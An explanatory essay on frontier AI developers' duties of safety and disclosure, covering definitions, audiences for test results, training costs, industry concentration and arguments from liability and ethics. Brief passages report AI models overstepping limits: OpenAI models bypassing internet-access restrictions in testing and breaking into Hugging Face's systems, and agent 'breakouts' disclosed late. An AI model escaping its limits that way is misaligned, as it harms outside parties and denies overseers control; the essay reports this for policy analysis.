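# Corporate responsibility for safety and transparency in frontier AI

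## What can a frontier AI developer disclose, and to whom?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time and the systems that run on them. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train most of these models, and their staff usually learn what a new model can do before anyone outside has used it. Much of the policy debate concerns a few severe harms: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and models that escape their developer's control. Corporate responsibility covers both what a company should do to prevent such harms and what it should disclose about its efforts. People disagree about how much it should disclose, to whom, and whether the law should require it.

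### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. Lawmakers usually go by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which the developer can estimate before training starts. *California SB 53* (2025), as archived by AGORA, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Running at full speed, 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about twelve days to reach it.

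The European Union's compute threshold for its strictest duties is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's, and its AI Office can also designate smaller models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that three models were above California's threshold and around fifteen more were between the two. One of the three, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, will always be above the compute threshold, but its performance is now more than a year behind that of newer models, so definitions based on compute and on performance can classify it differently.

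The developer is the organisation that trains the model. OpenAI is the developer of GPT-4.5, while a bank that uses it for customer service is only a customer. Brundage and colleagues also count as a developer a company that significantly extends what an existing model can do.

In a safety framework, a developer sets out which severe risks it tests for, the thresholds at which it acts, and what it does when a model reaches one. Twelve companies had published a framework when METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, released its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR quotes, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology once it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. OpenAI may then release the model only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk.

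A system card, or model card, is a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, limits and safeguards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for such reports proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, notes that the card for OpenAI's o3 model includes a published test of laboratory protocols whose questions OpenAI had changed from multiple choice to open-ended.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Anthropic's staff, for instance, used the company's Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) prefer a wider definition that also covers publicly available models if the company gives them privileged work, such as generating training data or maintaining the code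 that trains the next model. Under the narrower definition, a model stops counting as internally deployed once it is released, even if it remains the company's most important research assistant.

A safety incident is an event in which a model causes harm, escapes its developer's control or is stolen. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of OpenAI models that bypassed limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Laws differ on which incidents a developer must report. California's definition requires death or bodily injury, so it does not cover the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, if nobody is hurt. Under the European rules, according to CSIS, a serious cybersecurity breach is enough to count as a reportable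 incident.

### Duties to act and duties to tell

Safety duties require a developer to test its model for dangerous abilities, secure the weights against theft, limit what users can get out of the model, and monitor how people use it. Transparency duties require the developer to say what it tested, what it found, and what it did in response. A company can meet one kind of duty and neglect the other. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to grade only reporting, and they point out that a system card can satisfy the standard even if the tests it describes are badly flawed, as long as outsiders have enough information to see the flaws. Conversely, a company could guard its weights very well and publish nothing about how it does so.

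Statutes sometimes combine transparency and safety duties. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. Publishing the framework is a transparency duty, and complying with it is a safety duty. The safety duty is unusual because the developer chooses most of what it must comply with.

### What there is to disclose

Some of what a developer can disclose concerns the compute and data used to train the model. Compute can be given as a single figure, but data is harder to describe. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes increasing levels of detail that a company might share with an outside evaluator, up to a full breakdown of its datasets with examples and an account of how it selected them. This breakdown helps evaluators infer which dangerous things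 a model may have learned, but it is also valuable to competitors.

A test result is evidence about what a model can do, but it can be poor evidence. A model may do badly on questions about weapons because it lacks the knowledge, because a safeguard made it refuse, or because the testers did not know how to elicit its full ability. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also discloses which safeguards were on and how the testers tested the model.

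How much a developer can safely disclose about its safeguards depends on the kind of safeguard. In their paper on internal deployment, Charnock and colleagues distinguish the training that shapes a model's general behaviour, which a company can mostly describe without harm, from the mechanisms that catch particular violations, where a detailed description could help someone evade them. They also ask specific questions about internal use, including which tasks the company uses the model for, whether it works unsteered for minutes or days, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

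Finally, a developer can report incidents and a model's effects after release, such as how often users defeat its safeguards, or whether people are being harmed in ways that no single conversation would show. Brundage and colleagues count addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm among these harms.

### One finding, three audiences

An invented case, which borrows some details from the sample texts in STREAM, shows how the significance of the same information depends on who reads it. Before releasing a new model, a developer gives it 48 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. With its refusals switched off, the model scores 81 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for science undergraduates. In one session, it correctly explains to a tester why a culture of a dangerous virus keeps failing. The company's biologists conclude that the model gives useful help with a dangerous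 pathogen. The company adds a classifier, a smaller model that screens conversations and blocks those on the subject, and goes ahead with the release.

The public could learn much of this from the system card. If the company followed STREAM, the card would describe the threat behind the test (say, a few people with undergraduate biology and about $15,000), the number of questions, the model's score beside the undergraduates', and the safeguards in force during the test. It would state which score would have ruled the danger out, and whether the company chose that score before or after it saw the results. It would also include the company's conclusion and a sample question with the name of the virus and the laboratory steps blacked out. The card would omit the name of the virus, the transcript, the wording that drew out the answer, and how the classifier works.

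Developers omit these details for different reasons. The transcript itself contains the dangerous help, so a person who had it would not need the model. A full account of the classifier would show an attacker what to evade. The testing method may be a trade secret. SB 53, in AGORA's copy, permits redactions to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and to comply with other laws. The developer must generally describe what kind of material it removed and why, and must keep the full text for five years. However, a reader still cannot tell whether a redaction hides the name of a virus or an embarrassing result. McCaslin and colleagues therefore recommend that the developer give the missing details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the card.

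A regulator, meaning a public body with legal powers over the developer, could receive the name of the virus, the transcript and the record of every attempt to defeat the classifier. It could ask government biologists for a second opinion and compare the case with what other companies report. The law often requires developers to disclose less than a regulator could receive. Under SB 53, a large developer would have to summarise its risk assessment and the results in a public report on the model. It would not have to report the finding to California's Office of Emergency Services as a critical safety incident, because nobody has come to harm. That office also receives a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The virus would appear there only if the developer had considered the risks of using the model internally. Governments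 also get some details outside these legal requirements. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), several developers already share many details of their tests with outside organisations such as national AI safety institutes.

The auditor has to check whether the developer's account is true. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Here the auditor would put the 48 questions to the model again with its refusals turned off, read the transcripts, ask the biologists whether any of them had disagreed, and try to get past the classifier. An auditor may see more than anyone else outside the company but be free to disclose very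 little of it. Brundage and colleagues would send the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and give everyone else a summary or a redacted version.

Charnock and colleagues also distinguish four levels of publication in their paper on embedded assessments, where outside evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's: no information, a statement that the review took place, a summary report, and a detailed report. They favour the detailed report, with the evaluator controlling the text and required to indicate whether any redaction is material to the conclusions. In the virus example, the public part might still be a single sentence saying that the auditor repeated the test, got a similar score, and found that the classifier works as the company describes. Readers would then have more than the company's word to rely on, without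 any biology being disclosed.

Companies restrict information internally in much the same way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic policy under which staff would receive summaries with highly sensitive details removed, while the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, would receive the underlying capability report before a release.

### From company policy to binding standard

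Whether any of these readers receives information depends on who made the disclosure rules and who can enforce them. The arrangements under debate range from policies a company sets for itself to standards a state imposes.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The developer | The developer, its board, and any outsider it invites | Criticism; the developer can also change the rule |
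| Joint voluntary commitment | Several companies, often together with governments | No agency; researchers and journalists compare conduct with the pledge | Criticism, including from the other parties |
| Mandatory disclosure | A legislature, which lists what developers must reveal | A public agency or a state's lawyers | Penalties for silence or for false statements |
| Mandatory audit | A legislature, which orders the audit and names the yardstick | An independent auditor | Whatever the statute attaches to a missing or failed audit |
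| Binding safety standard | A legislature or regulator, which sets what developers must do or achieve | A public agency, sometimes with its own inspectors | Penalties, or an order to correct, withhold or withdraw the model |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the least binding kind of commitment, a voluntary policy that the company can change on its own. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of it, from v1.0 in September 2023 to v3.4. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are also voluntary, but companies made them jointly. Sixteen signed on at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. California's SB 53 mostly mandates disclosure. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation. In SB 315, Illinois lawmakers added a requirement that large developers hire a third party every year to audit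 their compliance.

Among the bills that CSIS compares, California's SB 1047 is the clearest American example of a binding safety standard. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains that requirement.

Some arrangements combine voluntary commitments with legal duties. Companies choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but the code explains how to meet duties imposed by the EU's AI Act. Under SB 53, the penalty also applies to a large developer that fails to comply with its own safety framework. The state can therefore enforce the company's commitments until the company changes them, which it may do if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

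## Why do private companies build almost all of the most capable models?

Companies built 87 of the 95 notable AI models that appeared in 2025, or about 92 per cent. This count comes from the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, and draws on Epoch AI's database. Companies and universities built another five models together, a university built one alone, and other kinds of organisations built two. OpenAI built the most models, with 19, followed by Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11.

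Academic institutions' share of large-scale machine-learning models fell from about 65 per cent in 2012 to 10 per cent in 2023, according to an estimate cited by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

### What counts as notable

Epoch AI classes a model as notable if it meets any one of several criteria. A model qualifies if it has more than 5,000 citations or more than a million monthly users, has been the best in the world at a task of genuine interest, or is historically important. It also qualifies if it cost more to train than $1 million or 1 per cent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Epoch's staff can add other models at their discretion.

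Some of these tests almost automatically favour companies. Few universities run a product with a million users, and the training-cost threshold rises with the cost of the most expensive model. If that model cost $500 million, another would need to cost $5 million to qualify on cost alone. Academic work can meet the citation test more easily, but a paper usually takes years to collect 5,000 citations, so the test rarely helps a university model in its first year.

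"Notable" is also a much wider category than "frontier". A notable weather-forecasting model counts as much as the best chatbot. Epoch calls a model "frontier" only if it was in the top ten by training compute when it came out. In the AI Index's data, the models that used the most training compute came from companies, so industry's share of frontier models is probably above 92 per cent.

The database also omits some models. It includes only those whose existence is reliably documented, so it misses any that companies have kept secret. Less prominent models can take months to be added, and coverage of fields such as audio generation is thin. Secret models would add to the companies' total, while some of the late entries might add to the universities'. With the count at 87 to 8, it would take a great many late entries to change the overall result.

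### What one training run costs

The most obvious cause is the price of training, and a rough calculation gives an idea of its size. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times California's threshold. Suppose also that each of its chips performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Nvidia's H100, a chip common in AI data centres, can in theory perform about 10¹⁵, so this assumes that 40 per cent of the capacity goes into useful work and the rest is lost to delays and faults. Then:

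5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds, or about 350 million chip-hours.

At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $700 million.

All of these inputs are assumptions rather than figures from a developer's accounts. The rental price probably makes the estimate too high for a company with its own chips. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that estimates based on cloud prices are about twice the cost to an owner, which would bring the run down to $350 million. But the calculation covers only the final, successful run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a model's whole development, including experiments and failed attempts, takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as the final run. At $2 an hour, that would cost between $840 million and $2.8 billion, excluding salaries.

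A developer that trains on its own hardware also has to buy it first. Cottier and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI published in 2023, cost about $40 million in electricity and hardware depreciation. The hardware cost about $800 million. The lower figure is the right one for judging whether a model earns back its cost, but a university that wanted to train GPT-4 on its own hardware would have needed the $800 million.

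Public budgets are small compared with these sums. The most expensive government machines in Pilz and colleagues' data, Frontier and El Capitan, each cost about $600 million in hardware, less than renting chips for the single run in the example. That run would take about two years and nine months on the whole of Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with the same 40 per cent efficiency. Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built for about $7 billion, could finish it in ten weeks.

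United Nations University's *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us* reports that the US federal government awarded about $20.4 billion in AI-related contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024. That averages $1.7 billion a year across all agencies and all kinds of AI work, and one training run would cost about two-fifths of that yearly amount.

### Who owns the machines

In June of every year from 2019 to 2023, the leading AI supercomputer in Pilz and colleagues' data belonged to a public body, first in the United States, then in China, then in the United States again. By June 2024 the leading machine belonged to Meta, and by March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus. Companies' share of total AI supercomputing performance rose from less than 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60 per cent to about 15 per cent.

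These shares come from a dataset that covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and Pilz and colleagues warn that adding one system can shift the shares. But governments tend to disclose more about their supercomputers than companies do, so the true private share may be higher.

Pilz and colleagues attribute the change to a cycle of investment. Around 2019, the largest machines were scientific instruments used for many kinds of research. Then models such as GPT-3 showed that a large training run could produce something people would pay for. Investors funded better machines, and the better models trained on them attracted more users and investment. The performance of the leading company machines grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.9 for public ones. At those rates, the ratio of company to public performance grows nearly sixfold in five years.

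Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft spent $207 billion on AI-related capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to a Business Standard editorial, *AI capex boom* (2026). They expect to spend nearly $750 billion over the full year, more than a thousand times the cost of the example run. Much of this capacity will serve customers rather than train frontier models. The companies may not be able to keep spending at this rate, as three of the four had negative cash flow in the quarter and investors became alarmed.

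A developer does not need to own its chips. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Tom's Hardware estimates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic's signed contracts for capacity total roughly $800 billion. The prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, also shows how closely developers and chip owners depend on each other. Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, and that both, along with Microsoft, sell it computing power, resell its Claude models and compete with it.

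### Pay, data and revenue

Researchers and engineers are the other large expense. Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development cost of four models published between 2020 and 2023, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Research staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent, computing hardware for 47 to 64 per cent, and energy for only 2 to 6 per cent. In their estimate, a typical researcher or engineer costs about $330,000 a year. Base salaries are around $150,000, but company shares can add $35,000 to $490,000. A public laboratory might be able to match the salary, but it has no shares to offer. When shares are excluded, the staff portion of the cost falls to between 19 and 33 per cent.

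Data probably matters too, though there is less evidence for this. A company with a popular product can see what people ask for and where its model fails, and it may train its next model on some of its users' conversations. It can also pay to license training material, as Amazon did with the *New York Times*'s content in May 2025. It is hard to say how much of an advantage this gives, because the leading developers disclose so little about their data.

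Some evidence suggests that careful work can make up for a model's smaller size. Stanford HAI describes Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, as comparable on several benchmarks to xAI's Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many parameters. The Allen Institute achieved its model's performance largely by cleaning and selecting the training data. But Stanford HAI's description is generous, since its chart for the mathematics exam it gives as an example shows the earlier Olmo 3 scoring 78.1 per cent and Grok 4 scoring 92.7 per cent.

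Revenue from one model can pay for the next, though Anthropic's accounts show that this is recent. In the first half of 2026, the company took in $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that it spent at least another $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use. That would pay for eight training runs of the size in the example, and is about three and a half times what the US government spent on AI contracts and grants in an average year.

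According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $7.33 billion in 2025, more than its revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, and it made an operating loss of more than $8 billion. Investors made up the difference because they expected a return. Access to capital before revenue may be what separates companies from universities most sharply, because a university can apply for a grant but cannot sell a stake in the profits of a future model.

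### Why outsiders cannot check

This concentration produces an information asymmetry, in which developers know much more about their models than the people who depend on their decisions. In most sciences, researchers can check a result by repeating the experiment, but repeating a frontier training run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require details that developers often do not publish. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and only four with open-source code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of the largest models.

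Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand chips, even for a short period, can be too expensive for academic researchers. With 3,000 chips, the example run would take about thirteen years.

Outside researchers can still study the finished product. The most common form of release in 2025 (45 of the 95 models) was access through an API, which lets outside software send a model questions and receive its answers. API access is enough to find out how a model behaves for an ordinary customer, but often not enough to test a safety claim. Suppose a developer announces that its model, even without safeguards, would be little help to someone growing a dangerous virus. A university biologist who asks about the virus through the API may get a refusal, and only the developer can give her a version with the refusals switched off.

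Pilz and colleagues expect governments to find it harder to track what new models can do and how much AI computing capacity their own countries have. They suggest governments could require companies to report the performance of their largest machines and the total size of their infrastructure.

Cost explains only part of the asymmetry. In 2020, notable models with open-source training code were about as common as those without released code. A company that spends $700 million on a model can still publish how it built the model, and the fall in the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index from 58 to 40 in 2025 reflects choices as well as expense. High costs keep outsiders from investigating for themselves, so they depend on what the developer chooses to disclose.

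### Open weights, Chinese developers and public alternatives

The most serious objection to this account is that many strong models are open to anyone. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so a researcher can download a model, remove its safeguards and examine its internals without asking permission. The best open models are also close to the best closed ones. The gap almost disappeared in 2024 and widened again to 3.3 per cent in 2025, according to United Nations University. The biologist could run her virus questions on an open model and learn a good deal about what models of that strength can do.

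She would still not have checked the developer's claim, which was about a different model. Two models that perform similarly overall can differ greatly in a particular skill, such as virology. Developers also seldom release the code and data that produced open weights, so outsiders can examine the model's internals but cannot rebuild it. And companies develop most of the strong open models, and can decide to keep the next one closed.

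The best Chinese models are now close to the best American ones. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* reports that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025, and that by March 2026 the best American model was ahead by 2.7 per cent. On the Arena Leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes, Alibaba and DeepSeek were within 25 points of the leading American companies. On the usual scale for such rankings, a 25-point lead means that users prefer the leader's answer about 54 per cent of the time.

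Chinese developers got this far with much less private money. Private investment in AI was 23 times higher in the United States than in China, although this comparison understates Chinese spending because it excludes the state's investments through government guidance funds. State funding can therefore replace some private capital, but companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek still do the work, and their engineers hold the detailed knowledge of the models. Chinese officials can perhaps see more of that knowledge than American officials can, but a regulator in Brussels or Sacramento cannot obtain a Chinese developer's internal test results any more easily than OpenAI's.

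Government testing institutes address the asymmetry more directly, because testing a finished model costs far less than training one. Their staff may also be able to draw on classified weapons knowledge that a company lacks. An institute with access to the model without its safeguards could settle the biologist's question in a few weeks. But unless the law gives the institute a right of access, the developer decides which models it can test, when, and in what form. The institute also tests a model only after the developer has made the main decisions about training.

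Public computing programmes aim to give researchers computing power they could not otherwise afford. Examples include the National AI Research Resource in the United States and CalCompute, the public cluster planned under California's SB 53. According to United Nations University, Europe and Central Asia had 44 state-backed AI supercomputing clusters in 2025, up from 3 in 2018. Latin America, South Asia, and the Middle East and North Africa each had fewer than ten.

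The number of clusters matters less than their size. Frontier, one of the most expensive public machines ever built, has roughly the computing power of 14,600 H100 chips. That is less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, which Stanford HAI puts at about 17.1 million. Machines on this scale are useful for studying open-weight models and training smaller ones. Renting 3,000 chips for a month at the example's price would cost about $4.4 million, which a public programme could reasonably afford.

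A programme would need about 160,000 chips to finish the example frontier training run in three months. At the price xAI paid per chip for Colossus, these would cost $5.6 billion, more than nine times the price of the Frontier supercomputer. The programme would then have to keep spending to stay at the frontier, because the hardware cost of the leading machine has roughly doubled every year since 2019.

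## What responsibilities follow from holding this capability?

Knowing more than other people does not by itself create a duty to them, but frontier models could also seriously harm people who have no dealings with the developer. The case for special duties rests on four facts: developers know the most about their models, they are best placed to prevent harm, they profit while others bear part of the risk, and the people exposed never agreed to it. Each fact needs a moral premise to create a duty, and some of these premises are easier to accept than others.

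### From control to duty

Suppose a developer's biologists find that a new model can help someone grow a dangerous virus. The argument from knowledge is that anyone who knows of a serious danger to others, and can easily warn them, should do so. Most people would accept this about a landlord who knows that a boiler is leaking gas. But developers may not always know of the danger. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, OpenAI and other AI companies often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. If the duty covered only what a company already knew, a company could avoid it by not looking. The argument must therefore include a duty to investigate, which comes from the developer's unique access to the model.

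Under the argument from prevention, the duty falls on whoever can most easily prevent the harm. This is often the developer, which can change the training, add safeguards, secure the weights or withhold the model. Hospitals can prepare for epidemics and software companies can fix flaws in their programs, but each protects against only one of the many ways someone could misuse a model. Sometimes a customer is better placed than the developer to prevent harm, such as when a bank lets a model make payments without a spending limit and a loss results.

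The third argument concerns externalities, costs that fall on people outside a transaction and so are left out of the price. A subscriber compares a chatbot's price with its usefulness, and the developer compares the price with the cost of running the model. Neither pays for a slightly higher chance of an epidemic. Anthropic's prospectus warns investors of possible "catastrophic or existential risks to society", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Someone who buys shares after reading this accepts the risk in return for part of the profits. A farmer in Kenya bears the risk without the profits, although he may benefit from a medicine that the model helps discover. The externality gives the developer a reason to reduce the harm or pay for it, but not necessarily to stop building models.

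Lack of consent is harder to turn into a workable rule. Drivers put pedestrians at risk without asking them, and a company that needed eight billion people to agree could do nothing. People usually consent to such risks indirectly, through governments that set speed limits and license drivers. But neither people nor their governments can accept or reject a risk they haven't heard of. Under this argument, companies should therefore disclose the risks first, and governments should then decide whether to accept them.

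### A duty separate from the state's

The best-developed statement of corporate duty is the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. Under these principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, and companies have their own responsibility to respect human rights. This responsibility applies even if the state neglects its duty, and it goes beyond obeying national law. So a developer could not excuse a failure to test by saying that no law required it.

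To meet this responsibility, a company needs a public policy, due diligence, and a way to put right the harm it causes. Due diligence means assessing actual and possible harms, acting on the findings, tracking whether the response works, and telling people outside the company how it responded. The company has to consider risks to other people as well as to itself, and to repeat the assessment before major decisions such as a product launch. Companies whose work carries severe risks should report formally, with enough information for readers to judge whether the response was adequate. The report should not endanger anyone or breach legitimate commercial confidentiality. A developer could therefore leave out the name of a virus, but would still have to report that its model helps people grow it.

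A company's obligations also depend on how it is involved in a harm. If a developer's own agents break into another company's systems, the developer has caused the harm and should stop it. If a customer uses the model to write malicious software, the developer may have contributed to the harm, or may be connected to it only through the business relationship. In either case it should use its leverage over the customer, for instance by closing the account. A developer that has published a model's weights can't cut off users this way, so it has to do most of the work of preventing misuse before publication.

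The United Nations principles create no new obligations in international law. Under them, companies are to judge the severity of a harm by its scale, its scope and whether anyone can remedy it. A possible pandemic is therefore a high priority, but the principles do not specify how low a developer must keep the chance of causing such a catastrophe, for example whether one in a million is low enough.

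### Friedman's objection

The economist Milton Friedman (1970), in *A Friedman doctrine*, rejected the idea that business has a social responsibility. He argued that only people have responsibilities, and that a corporate executive is an employee of the company's owners. The executive's job is to run the business as they wish, which usually means making as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom". In Friedman's view, an executive who spends money on a social purpose beyond what the law or the company's interest requires, for example by cutting pollution more than the law demands, is spending someone else's money. It comes from the owners through lower returns, from customers through higher prices, or from employees through lower wages.

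In effect, this executive is taxing people and deciding how to spend the proceeds. Those are functions of government, subject to elections, legislatures and courts. The executive would be legislator, administrator and judge, although nobody elected him. Friedman also doubted that such an executive would do much good. Skill at running a company does not make him an expert on inflation, the owners may dismiss him, and customers may leave for less scrupulous competitors. Friedman replied to people who say politics is too slow for urgent problems by arguing that they have failed to persuade their fellow citizens and want to get their way undemocratically.

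The point about competitors is a serious one for AI. If one developer delays a model for six months and loses customers to another that releases a similar model immediately, its owners lose money and the public may be no safer. Friedman's point about expertise is weaker here, because a developer's biologists may understand the model's dangers better than any legislator. That expertise helps them estimate the risk but gives them no special authority to decide whether the public should bear it.

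People who don't care about shareholders can object for the same reason. Suppose a developer calculates that releasing a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people, an expected loss of 100 lives, and predicts that the model's medical uses will save thousands. Even if the calculation is right, a company that acts on it makes a choice that belongs to the people affected or their representatives. An overcautious company has the same problem, because it decides on its own to withhold the medical benefits from patients.

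OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appears to accept part of this responsibility. According to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026), he told the council that no level of catastrophic AI risk is acceptable and called for global standards. But nobody can show that the risk from a frontier model is zero, so someone still has to decide how much risk to accept.

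### Which duties survive?

Friedman based his defence of the market on voluntary cooperation, in which people can decline to take part if they don't benefit. A person who catches a virus made with the help of a model she has never used had no such choice. Friedman accepted that society sometimes has to decide by political means, so he would address this kind of harm through law rather than rely on an executive's conscience. But legislators can write a sensible law only if they know what the models can do, and they get much of that information from developers.

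His objection therefore still leaves companies with a duty to be honest in what they disclose. His rule for business forbids "deception or fraud", and a company breaks it if it calls a model safe after its tests found otherwise. He did not require companies to volunteer bad news, though, so a duty of full disclosure would have to come from the law or the owners' wishes. The democratic objection itself supports full disclosure. If the public should decide what risk is acceptable, it needs the test results whether or not the developer's shareholders want to publish them.

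The duty to test remains along with the duty to disclose, because a company that has not looked for dangers has nothing to disclose. The duty to secure model weights mostly remains too. Owners want to protect weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, but they may spend only what the weights are worth to them, which could be much less than the harm a thief could do.

Risk limits that a company sets for itself are the hardest to justify. On Friedman's view, a company may accept an expensive delay beyond what the law requires only if the delay serves its owners, perhaps by avoiding lawsuits. On the democratic view, the company has no right to choose the limit at all. But until a legislature sets one, a developer decides how much risk other people bear each time it releases a model, even if it has abolished its own thresholds. A self-set limit is easiest to defend if it is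 temporary and published with the reasons for it, so that lawmakers can replace it. There is also some reason to make it strict, because part of the burden of delay falls on investors, who chose to take part, though patients waiting for a new medicine would bear some of it too.

### What the duty of care requires

Negligence law already has a way to decide how much a company should spend to protect others. Under the Hand formula, which takes its name from the American judge Learned Hand, a company should take a precaution if the cost is less than the probability of the harm it prevents multiplied by the size of that harm. Suppose $50 million of testing would cut the chance of a $10 billion harm by one percentage point:

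0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million.

The testing costs half of what it saves, so the developer owes the people at risk that testing. More generally, *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) defines the right level of care as the one that minimises x + p(x)L, where x is the cost of care, p(x) is the probability of an accident given that care, and L is the loss. At that level, another dollar spent on care would prevent a dollar of expected loss.

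The calculation changes if the developer cannot pay for all the harm. A developer with $2 billion can lose no more than that in court, so the same testing reduces its expected payments by only $20 million (0.01 × $2 billion). Skipping the test saves it $30 million but leaves society as a whole $50 million worse off. Lawyers call such a company "judgment proof". Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

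This version of the example assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care pays nothing, which gives it a stronger reason to be careful. If a $50 million test lowers the risk from 3 to 2 per cent, a company that skips it can expect to pay 3 per cent of $2 billion, or $60 million, so it will prefer to test. If the test lowers the risk from 1 per cent to zero, skipping it costs an expected $20 million, so the company will not test. Testing becomes worthwhile for the company when the risk without it exceeds 2.5 per cent. This assumes that a court can establish what care was due and whether the company took it, which is difficult if the company holds most of the evidence.

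The largest developers could easily pay for a $10 billion harm. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments in mid-2026 at about $131 billion. But a pandemic could cost far more. If it cost $10 trillion, cutting its probability by one percentage point would be worth $100 billion to society. The same cut would save Anthropic only $1.3 billion in expected losses if it could lose no more than its reserves, or $15 billion if its owners could lose the entire $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports for its share sale. Liability therefore gives rich developers too little incentive mainly for the worst harms, which safety frameworks are meant to prevent.

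Insurance could in principle fill the gap, but a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy it. If a company with $2 billion in assets bought $10 billion of cover, four-fifths of its premium would pay for losses it would never bear itself. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers requiring companies to hold enough assets or buy enough cover, but either rule may exclude some small companies that ought to be in the business. Compulsory insurance tends to make companies more careful if the insurer can observe their precautions and less careful if it cannot, so an AI insurer would need to see the developer's tests. If damages are the only sanction, bills that would write a duty of care into statute are also limited by what a company can pay.

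### Can its legal form bind a company?

Friedman allowed that some owners want something other than profit, as the founders of a hospital may. If investors know that a company has a public purpose when they buy in, its managers are not misusing their money by pursuing that purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI Group, which runs OpenAI's business, are public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company, and a stated public benefit.

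This allows directors to give up some profit but does little to make them do so. The board decides how to weigh the interests and what to report about benefits and harms, according to a nonprofit scholar's article in The Conversation, *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. Delaware's statute lets shareholders with a large enough stake sue over the balance, but not members of the public, so someone harmed by a model would have to rely on ordinary liability law. So far, the form has mostly changed what companies tell investors. Anthropic warns them that it might delay or abandon opportunities for its purpose, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

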